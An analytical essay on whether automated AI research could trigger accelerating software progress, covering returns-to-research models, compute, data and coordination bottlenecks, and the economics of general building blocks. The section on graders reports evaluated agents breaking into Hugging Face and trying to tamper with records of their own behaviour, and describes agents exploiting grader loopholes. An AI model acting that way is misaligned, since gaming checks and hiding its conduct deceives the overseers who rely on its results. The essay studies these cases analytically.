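Here L is the number of human researchers, X is the amount of AI labour measured in human researchers, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ describes how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which means that extra work can only partly make up for the shortfall.

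Suppose a company has 100 researchers and AI can do half of their tasks. Even with unlimited chips, the company can't produce more research than about 590 people would without AI, because its staff still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, this limit rises to about 37,000 people. But if the company's chips can supply the labour of only 300 researchers, its 100 staff and the AI together can't produce more than 400 researchers would. Making the AI more capable would only spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

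Sustained acceleration requires both limits to rise fast enough, so each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, the calculation is the same as before:

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The rest is split equally between two estimates for language-model training and one for computer vision. Dropping Gundlach and colleagues' very low figure and reweighting the others would raise r_E to about 1.26, so even the small margin above 1 depends on how much we trust that study.

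Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, assuming that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The lengths of METR's test tasks then give an estimate of how much work each increase in the horizon automates. By this estimate, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The capability version of r is

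$$r_C = \frac{k\, s\, g_h}{(1-\sigma)\, g_R}$$

where g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon, s is the share of that growth due to software, k describes how quickly long tasks become rare, and g_R is the growth rate of research staff. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli credits 46% of its growth to software. The central estimate of r_C is 3.45.

The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. But r_C would still be about 1.4 at the low end of Tadepalli's range for k, with the other inputs unchanged. The assumption about task length seems more doubtful. Choosing which experiment to run next may take a person only a few minutes, yet models are worse at it than at programming jobs that take hours. If short tasks like this remain hard to automate, this estimate of r_C could be much too high.

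### Why 49% isn't a probability

To measure how uncertain the result is, Tadepalli drew values for all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only capability grew fast enough in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. The 95% intervals were 0.45 to 2.52 for r_E and 0.60 to 8.22 for r_C.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the chance of a software intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone. The ranges were chosen to cover the published estimates, and the data are noisy and describe past AI development. Even someone who believed the model completely couldn't get a precise probability from these ranges and data.

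The result is close to a half because the smaller of the two values of r decides the outcome in each draw, and the median of that smaller value is 0.99. Draws centred so close to 1 will land above 1 about half the time, whatever their spread. So the 49% mostly reflects how close the central estimate is to the threshold, which we could already see from an r_E of 1.07.

The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Both conditions held in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

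The model leaves out the compute that experiments use, which makes acceleration look easier than it is. It also always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe full automation, and it counts better-than-human research judgement only as a gain in efficiency. The last two simplifications could make acceleration look harder than it is.

### When fields of research feed one another

Assuming fixed hardware simplifies the calculation, but AI can also help design chips, and better chips can run more AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are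 strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A simplified case with two fields shows how loops combine. Let A be the software level and H the quality of chips, so that total AI research effort is proportional to A × H. If everything grows steadily, software grows r_A times as fast as research effort, and chips grow r_H times as fast. But research effort itself grows at the sum of the two rates. With g for the growth rate of research effort,

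$$g = r_A\, g + r_H\, g$$

which is possible only if r_A + r_H = 1. If the sum is larger, the loop returns more than steady growth needs, and growth accelerates. A software loop with an r of 0.8 and a chip-design loop with an r of 0.3 would each fade alone, but together they reach 1.1.

Forethought uses this rule and thinks that chip design alone is well above the threshold. It starts from a historical r of about 5 for all spending on hardware research, then reduces this to 3 because only about 60% of the inputs are mental work. It doubles this because better chips also let developers train more capable models, then lowers the result to about 4 because the easiest gains are running out. On these rough numbers, it gives a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate alone, 65% for chip design alone and 75% for the two together.

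But we can't tell from the sum how soon growth would accelerate. A chip design has no effect on AI research until somebody manufactures the chips, whereas a software improvement can be in use within days. So the chip loop could be stronger than the software loop and still contribute little in the first year.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields led within six years to a singularity, a date at which the quantity in the model becomes infinite. They also found that this result holds even if AI can't yet do some tasks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

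### Which equations give explosive growth

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how much of this explosive behaviour comes from the choice of equation. The standard model of a fully automated loop has the form

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}, \qquad p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Growth is exponential if p is exactly 1, but if p is even slightly larger, A becomes infinite at a finite date. In the case with r = 1.25, p is 1.2 and that date is about 46 months after full automation. Few people expect A to become infinite in reality, so the model must stop applying before then, but it could still describe a long period of acceleration.

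The equation leaves nothing between steady exponential growth and a singularity. Ord points out that other equations do. In general, dA/dt can be any positive function f(A), and the time until A becomes infinite is

$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

A singularity happens only if this integral is finite. If f(A) is A × log A, the growth rate rises forever, but the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity. Ord thinks growth could plausibly follow this form if A counts AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows.

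The more important objection is that real feedback loops proceed in steps. A developer must design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round the *generation time*. If every round takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so A can't become infinite by then, no matter how much each round improves it.

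With discrete steps, a singularity requires the rounds to shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. AI systems take two years to double computing speed, then run twice as fast and take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years. If the rounds instead took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit and there would be no singularity. The size of each gain hardly matters, as long as the gains add up to an unlimited total.

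Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while automation shortens each generation, settle into fast exponential growth once generations can't get any shorter, and eventually level off as the software approaches some limit. Part of this path would fit the standard model with r above 1 quite well, even though the acceleration was bound to end.

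This makes acceleration hard to judge from measurements. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Under the standard model, this pattern would point to a coming singularity, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, no singularity occurs. The outcome depends on the whole future path of f(A), so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity. Ord still treats an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests that developers also report their generation times.

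Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Capability indexes for AI have no natural units either, so a trend that accelerates on one index could be steady on another.

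Software efficiency avoids some of this ambiguity because it has a natural unit, the compute needed for a fixed result. But it measures how much AI labour a set of chips can supply, so Ord points out that a model based on it describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. AI systems could also use their research effort to become more capable, so Ord considers the efficiency model something of a lower bound.

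## What could stop the gains from compounding?

Even if the returns to research effort (r) are above 1, the loop depends on people, experiments, training runs, data and ways to check results. A shortage of any of these would slow the loop, but would end the acceleration only if the shortage got worse as the software improved.

Suppose three successive doublings of software efficiency would take 6, 5 and 4 months. If a practical problem makes every doubling take 50% longer, the doublings take 9, 7.5 and 6 months, so progress is slower but still accelerating. If the problem instead adds 50% to the time for the first doubling, 100% to the second and 200% to the third, they take 9, 10 and 12 months, so progress is slowing down.

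| Limit | It only slows the loop if | It ends the acceleration if |
|---|---|---|
| Work that only people can do | its share of research keeps shrinking fast enough | its share stops shrinking |
| Compute for experiments | better thinking can keep replacing experiments | every idea needs a large test |
| Training time | runs get shorter as methods improve | runs reach a minimum length and each brings no more than the last |
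| Splitting up the work | coordination improves fast enough to use the extra agents | coordination falls too far behind |
| Data | each round costs about the same extra effort | each round costs more than the last |
| Automatic grading | gains on gradable tasks carry over to the rest | gradable tasks run out of room to improve |

The evidence doesn't settle whether any of these limits would stop the gains from compounding. Two METR researchers considered several of them, didn't find overwhelming evidence for any, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

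### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists estimate how close the loop is to accelerating with hardware and staff held fixed. They follow an improvement all the way round. Better algorithms raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the better model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The loop accelerates if

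$$r \times a \times b > 1$$

Here a is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index, and b is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

The economists put b at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then accelerates only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, a rise of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025. If research productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, it rose only about 9% per point.

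This comparison is very rough. With Ho and Whitfill's central r of 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, slightly below the estimate. But the fourfold gain is probably too high, and it describes staff productivity, which is only part of research effort. The average may also hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last 4 would have added about 17%. The economists think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

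### Work that AI can't do yet

Suppose AI does a share p of a project's work s times as fast as before, while people do the rest at their old pace. If the project used to take one year, the human part now takes 1 − p years and the AI part takes p/s years, so

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the whole project goes about 9.2 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster raises this only to 9.9, and no AI speed can raise it above 10. But if AI does 99% of the work at the original 100-fold speed, the project goes about 50 times as fast.

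How quickly the human share shrinks therefore matters most. If it falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 to 20 and then to 40. This is the main reply to the objection, and it explains how Davidson and colleagues could find explosive growth in a model where some tasks remained unautomated. Tadepalli's condition on capability also concerns how quickly the human share shrinks. The formula also assumes that projects keep the same mix of work, but a team with cheap AI labour might test ten ideas instead of spending a week choosing one.

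Chan and colleagues point out that we lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Research judgement is one candidate. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, two participants thought AI systems would easily produce ideas but have more trouble telling good ones from bad. If people have to do that sorting, their work will grow as AI systems produce more ideas.

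The same arithmetic applies to the software. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost by slightly less than half. The economists call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls because AI isn't improving the other part.

A spurt can also end because a component has little room to improve. A low-level program that already gets 50% of a chip's maximum performance can at most double in speed. AI probably helps most with work like this, because speed tests are easy to run and reliable, so some of the recent gains may come from improvements that will run out.

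### Can researchers replace experiments?

Research takes labour (human or AI) and compute for experiments. The two are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. For example, careful researchers might learn from one well-designed experiment what others learn from ten. They are *complements* if each is of little use without the other, for example if every promising idea needs its own large test.

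Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here compares compute with labour. A standard formula for research effort is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights and compute fixed, extra labour raises research effort as follows:

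| | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 (complements) | 1.98-fold | 2.00-fold |
| σ = 1 (the dividing line) | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| σ = 2 (substitutes) | 30-fold | 2,550-fold |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a limit that no amount of AI labour can raise. Software progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next so much easier that progress would already be accelerating with a fixed team of people. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible.

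Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If developers respond by using a lot more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, so when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, developers used about 2.6% more compute per researcher.

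But the largest models also grew. If useful experiments have to grow with them, the relevant input is the number of experiments near that size. Each one became *more* expensive relative to wages, yet developers spent a growing share of their money on them, as people do with something they can't easily replace. This change made the estimate of σ −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

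The answer depends on an assumption about how research works, and 27 yearly observations are too few to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of each developer's training compute every year. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates wouldn't change, but if it varied over time, the second estimate could be badly distorted. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. Another method lowered it to 0.89, which is just on the complements side of 1 but too close to be conclusive.

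The best reply is that small experiments can sometimes predict how large models will behave, as the K2 team's learning-rate rule did. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a developer can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. However, Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this makes research faster without changing whether it accelerates. For the reply to work fully, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, so that each generation learned more from the same compute. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation, but nobody has shown that extrapolation can keep improving fast enough.

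Some discoveries may also be useless without larger training runs. In an essay on data limits, Forethought considers the case where algorithmic progress is half as fast when training compute is held constant. This would halve r, lowering Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.95, and the loop would fade. Forethought is generally optimistic about the loop but accepts that this limit could very plausibly block it.

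If progress needs more hardware, it can go only as fast as people can build data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute lengthens lead times by about a year. If recent growth continued, OpenAI would own a cluster worth a trillion dollars by about 2030. Allowing for the slower construction pushes that date back by roughly five years.

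### Waiting for training runs

Training a leading model takes about three months, so a discovery about pretraining can't improve the AI systems doing the research until the next run finishes. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) roughly estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency must double five times before progress goes twice as fast. With retraining, the developer also has to halve the length of a training run, and can use a sixth doubling to train an equally good model in half the time. Acceleration would therefore take about 20% longer.

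Retraining causes a much longer delay if full automation arrives suddenly, before developers have had a reason to shorten their training runs. In one version of Forethought's simulation, software efficiency becomes infinite 5 months after full automation if there is no retraining. It takes 10 months if training runs initially take 30 days, and 16 months if they initially take 100 days.

These calculations assume that training runs can keep getting shorter. Training adjusts a model many times in sequence, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last, so extra chips can't shorten a run indefinitely. If runs reached a minimum length, Ord's generation time would have a minimum too, and progress might settle into fast but steady growth.

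Developers can avoid some of the waiting by improving a model they have already pretrained. Further reinforcement learning, better tools and faster ways of running the model can all help the AI researchers without a new base model. Much of o3's lead over GPT-4o came this way. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such improvements can go.

### Splitting research among many agents

The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that adding researchers can't make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. The standard growth model allows for duplicated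 work but doesn't include this limit on speed.

Trammell therefore sets a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once:

$$\text{effective research effort} = \min(\text{research effort}, P)$$

P stands for "parallelization technology", meaning any tool that helps divide, coordinate and recombine work. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise P, because engineers could test many changes at once. In AI research, software that coordinates teams of agents also raises P.

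The outcome then depends on how fast P rises. If it keeps up with research effort, the standard model's prediction holds. If P rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the rest of the technology, growth still becomes explosive, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and read each other's logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in P. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

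Recent experiments suggest roughly where the gains from adding more agents level off. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including writing low-level programs and formal proofs. When agents worked separately and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 did.

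This levelling off is what we would expect from simple statistics. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

$$\text{average score} + \text{standard deviation} \times \sqrt{2\ln N}$$

for large N. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds only about 0.7 standard deviations.

On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried large teams of agents, the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten did better than one team of 100 on all four. Agents in a small team could build on each other's discoveries, and the separate teams could follow different approaches.

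Better coordination can raise the limit on how much adding agents helps. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents claim their own subtasks, share findings and merge their work without a manager. They used it to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. The version built by one agent passed 34% of the automatic tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Adding agents therefore still helped at that scale, although the last eightfold increase added only about four percentage points. Rebuilding a program may also be unusually easy to split, since agents can work on different features at the same time.

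The results so far are less encouraging for AI research itself. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, but not on a version of Karpathy's autoresearch. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent that could run experiments in parallel started three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. The second problem looks fixable with better tools or a better model.

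Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same AI research problem for a fixed time, then measuring how the point of diminishing returns moves as coordination tools improve. Existing experiments cover parts of this, but they don't yet show whether coordination would improve fast enough as the feedback loop accelerates, so we can't tell which of Trammell's three cases applies.

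### Will the data run out?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate past gains in efficiency, and some of those gains probably came from better data. People have improved the data by filtering web text, paying experts for demonstrations, and building training environments from real software, all of which draw on existing human skill. Once AI systems are better than the experts, developers will need another source of better data.

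Forethought argues that AI can make better data from scratch, for example by thinking longer about each problem or setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. This takes more resources than copying experts, but Forethought expects it to increase the resources needed for each later step by about the same proportion, so it would slow the feedback loop but not stop progress from accelerating.

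Another obstacle is that models may have too few examples of a new method to use it well. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such collection will exist, and models that need many examples may be worse at using the replacement than at using the Transformer. Developers can generate examples or find ways for models to learn from fewer. Forethought calls this obstacle a "paradigm tax" and expects it to disappear once models can learn new ideas about as efficiently as people do.

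Both arguments are weakest in assuming that the extra cost stays about the same. Making data slightly better than the best human work may be much easier than making data far beyond it, especially if nobody can reliably judge the result. In that case, each step would cost more than the last, and data could end the acceleration. Forethought also accepts that a lack of data could delay full automation in the first place. There is plenty of code to train on but much less material that demonstrates good research judgement.

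### When agents learn to satisfy the grader

Automatic grading avoids much of the data problem, since a model can learn from its own attempts if a program can check them. But the grader may reward something other than what people wanted. For example, a speed test may accept a program that stores the expected answers instead of calculating them.

More attempts make loopholes in the grader a bigger problem. If one attempt in a thousand finds a loophole that gives a perfect score, the chance that at least one attempt finds it is about 1% with 10 attempts and over 99% with 5,000. A system that keeps the highest-scoring attempt will then almost certainly keep a cheat. Running more agents in parallel therefore requires better graders as well as better coordination.

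Agents may also try to learn about the grader directly. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their own behaviour. METR investigated in August 2026 and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. If agents like these were doing AI research, their scores could rise partly because they knew more about the test.

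To catch cheating, developers can keep some tests hidden, repeat promising results in a new setting and have people inspect them. Each check takes time or compute. If the checks take a constant share of the work, they only slow the feedback loop, but that share will grow if cheating gets harder to detect as models improve.

Reliable graders exist mainly for mathematics, code and games, but the loop can extend to AI research because much of that research is code with a measurable result, such as a faster program or a lower training loss. The economists therefore separate the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones useful in the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so progress in algorithms could accelerate while AI systems improved slowly at, say, managing a construction project. An investor could then own rapidly improving building blocks that did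 little for many services.

Forethought gives a reason to expect wider benefits. The algorithm used to train a model often works in other fields, even though the model itself may be useless there. The same learning algorithm trained systems to master chess and Go, and the Transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. An AI system working only on gradable tasks might therefore find an algorithm that can learn any job from a few examples.

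However, people developed those algorithms, and AI systems haven't yet discovered anything comparable. DiscoRL's learning rule comes closest. For now, the loop will probably bring the fastest gains where results are easy to check. Gains elsewhere depend on AI systems making discoveries like those algorithms.

### Friction inside organisations

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these limits in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert agrees that models are becoming central to AI development but expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, because each step loses some of the gain.

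Some of the gains are first lost in turning better scores into better products. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting there without making the model worse at other things. Agents are good at improving one number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert also recalls earlier excitement about AutoML, software that searched for better architectures and settings, but says it never changed the work of researchers like him.

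The second loss comes from supervision. A researcher gains a lot from having three or four agents, and some can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. The agents in Zhan and colleagues' experiment found their own tasks, which suggests this limit is less strict than Lambert expects, at least when the overall goal is clear.

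Finally, people decide who gets the compute. AI systems may be free to run small optimisations, but Lambert doubts that any company will let them spend billions of dollars on experiments without human involvement. The economists also point to political limits outside the companies. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

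Lambert wrote before METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but the finding is compatible with the essay's prediction of a year or more of rapid gains as developers automated the easier work. The frictions Lambert lists don't establish that progress will be linear, because a strong enough loop accelerates even if every step loses a fixed 30% of its gain. Lambert's stronger claim is that losses grow as developers add agents and compute, and the evidence for that comes mostly from experiments with groups of agents on single tasks.

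Human decisions can increasingly limit the pace of research even if people never get slower. Suppose a round of research takes 90 days of work and 10 days for managers to approve the next experiment. If AI cuts the work to 9 days, the round takes 19 days, and approval takes up more than half of it. If the work then gets ten times faster again, the round still takes almost 11 days. To keep accelerating, a company would have to make decisions faster too, or let AI systems make more of them.

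## Does automated research make a general building block more valuable?

Automated research probably makes general building blocks more valuable to society. But it may make any particular block less valuable to its owner, because faster research also brings its replacement sooner. So the answer depends on whether "more valuable" means the total benefit to everyone, the amount an owner can charge, or the return compared with putting the same effort into one service.

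A company can earn more by improving one service than by developing a general method, even when the general method benefits society more. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new method saves 1% for 1,000 services that each spend $1 million a year on computing, for a total benefit of $10 million a year. Many users would find a way around the method if it cost too much, so its owner can collect only $2 million a year. The same research team could have earned $3 million a year by improving just one service.

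Cheaper research doesn't change this ranking by itself. If AI cuts the cost of both projects by 90%, the general method still brings in two thirds as much as the specialised improvement. Automated research favours general blocks only if it raises their benefits, or the owner's share of those benefits, by more than it does for specialised improvements.

### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard theory of general-purpose technologies in 1995. Such a technology, like the steam engine or the electric motor, has many uses, keeps improving, and gives its users reasons to invent things of their own. Electric motors, for example, let factory owners rearrange machines that a central steam engine had driven through belts and shafts. The new layouts increased demand for motors, which gave manufacturers a reason to improve them further.

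Base models could work the same way. A better model makes new services possible, and the income from those services helps pay for the next model. Automated research may strengthen this cycle because it also makes services cheaper to build. If the number of services in the example rises from 1,000 to 3,000, the owner's income from the general method rises from $2 million to $6 million, twice what the team could earn by improving a single service. The new services have to use the shared method for this to happen, but research gains don't have to compound.

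The theory also explains why companies tend to invest too little in general-purpose technologies. The maker of a motor or a base model gets only part of the benefit from what its users invent. Each user ignores the benefit its inventions bring to other users by giving the maker more reason to improve the technology. A company that both makes a base model and builds services on it avoids some of this problem, but only for its own services.

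The benefits can also take a long time to arrive. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models an economy in which each new general-purpose technology needs other investments before it is useful. Output grows slowly or even falls while people make those investments, then grows faster. Electrification may have followed this pattern.

Very fast research could shorten the second phase. Suppose a company needs six months to rebuild its service around a new base model. If the next model comes out after two years, the company gets 18 months of full benefit from the first one. If the next model comes out after eight months, the company gets only two months and might sensibly skip the first one. Blocks that work in existing systems without changes, such as a faster attention program, mostly avoid this problem.

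### Inventing a method of invention

In a 1957 study, the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. This general technology let breeders develop a specialised, superior variety for each area, though no single variety was best for every farm.

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern apply this idea to AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), arguing that AI may do more for the economy as a general-purpose method of invention than by making existing work more efficient. They predict that companies will race to control large datasets and algorithms made for particular applications, and they don't expect the rewards to go mainly to owners of the general method. Similarly, a seed company can make its money from varieties for particular regions even if every competitor knows how to breed hybrids.

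If researchers could reliably predict from small experiments which training methods will work at full size, they would have a method of invention for AI research, one that would keep helping them whatever they worked on next. A 10% saving in training compute, by contrast, improves the software only once. In the growth model of the research loop, only the first kind of improvement gets multiplied.

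### How much the loop multiplies a lasting gain

In that model, δ is the productivity of research, λ accounts for duplicated work, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. Suppose a new method permanently raises δ by 1%.

With a fixed amount of research effort, the software level A after a long time t is roughly proportional to

$$(\delta t)^{1/\beta}$$

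so the 1% gain eventually raises the software level by about 1/β percent. The lead stops growing because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

When AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, better software also supplies more AI researchers. If r is below 1, the software level is then roughly proportional to

$$(\delta t)^{1/(\beta-\lambda)}$$

and the eventual gain is 1/(β − λ) percent. Comparing the two gives the loop's multiplier:

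$$\frac{1/(\beta-\lambda)}{1/\beta} = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The multiplier is 2 if r is 0.5 and 5 if r is 0.8. It is the sum of the gains from every round of the loop, counted as multiples of the original gain. The original gain counts as 1, the extra AI research it leads to adds r, the research that follows from that adds r², and so on. If r is 0.8, the series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … adds up to 5. If r is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, and the lead keeps growing for as long as the model applies.

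The effect of a productivity gain can take a very long time to reach the full multiplier. The table follows a 1% gain with λ = 1 and β = 1.25, so r = 0.8. With the loop, software first doubles after six months, and research without the loop starts at the same pace.

| Time since the gain | Software lead without the loop | Software lead with the loop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.52% | 1.10% | 2.1 |
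| 3 years | 0.68% | 2.12% | 3.1 |
| 10 years | 0.76% | 3.15% | 4.2 |
| Long run | 0.80% | 4.00% | 5.0 |

Today's multiplier is smaller because people still do much of the research. With partial automation, we replace r in the formula with the strength of the whole loop. That strength is about 0.56 based on the nine economists' figures, so the multiplier is about 2.3. The multiplier would be lower if Anthropic's staff overestimated how much AI helps them, which seems likely.

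Estimates of r for a fully automated loop are close to 1, where small changes in r have a large effect on the multiplier. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the multiplier from 5 to 10, and at 0.95 it reaches 20. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) finds a similar pattern for the whole economy. In its model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating 13% makes growth explosive. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. So improvements that help research can be worth far more than improvements that help only one service, although these figures assume that the remaining human tasks don't become a bottleneck.

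Even a large multiplier may not let a method's owner charge much more. If λ is 1, a 1% gain in research productivity does as much as 1% more chips for AI researchers. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on those chips would pay at most about $100 million a year for a method that provides this gain, since it could buy 1% more chips instead and get the same multiplier. The owner could charge more if no extra chips were available.

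### Why a one-time improvement doesn't get the multiplier

Many of the building blocks that AI has found so far improve the software once. For example, the 20 changes from Karpathy's autoresearch cut training time by 11%, but they didn't make the next round of research permanently more productive. If r is below 1, an improvement like this only makes progress happen sooner.

In the same case with r at 0.8, a discovery that immediately makes the software 10% more efficient saves the developer the 23 days it would otherwise have needed to get there. The developer stays 23 days ahead of where it would have been, but as progress slows, 23 days of progress produces a smaller percentage gain. The lead falls from 10% to 4.6% after three years and 2.0% after ten.

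If r is exactly 1, the lead stays at 10%. If r is above 1, the lead grows, even if the improvement happens only once. For example, if r is 1.25 and the first doubling again takes six months, a 10% lead grows to 56% after three years.

So while the loop is too weak to accelerate, a building block gets the long-run multiplier only if it keeps research more productive than it would otherwise have been. Being used by AI systems in their research isn't enough. Better graders, tools for coordinating agents, and ways to extrapolate from small experiments could do this. The Transformer comes close for a different reason, since its advantage over older designs keeps growing as developers add compute.

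### Where extra research effort pays most

We can compare general blocks with services directly by asking how a society should divide its researchers between them. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, solve this problem for an economy in which discoveries in one field help later research in others. In their model, a field should get more researchers if consumers value its products directly, or if many other fields build on its discoveries.

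Their solution adds up the benefits over successive rounds of research:

$$\text{best shares} \;\propto\; c\left(I + \frac{\Omega}{1+\varphi} + \frac{\Omega^2}{(1+\varphi)^2} + \cdots\right)$$

Here c lists how much consumers value each field's products, and the table Ω shows how much research in each field draws on knowledge from each of the others. The term I is the direct benefit to consumers, and each later term adds the benefits that arrive through one more round of research. φ is the rate at which society discounts the future, divided by the speed at which discoveries start helping other research. A high φ shrinks the later terms.

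We can apply this to an invented economy with two fields, building blocks and services, where consumers buy only services. Research on building blocks draws 80% of its knowledge from earlier work on blocks and 20% from services. Research on services draws equally on both. The formula then simplifies to

$$\text{best share for building blocks} = \frac{0.5}{0.7+\varphi}$$

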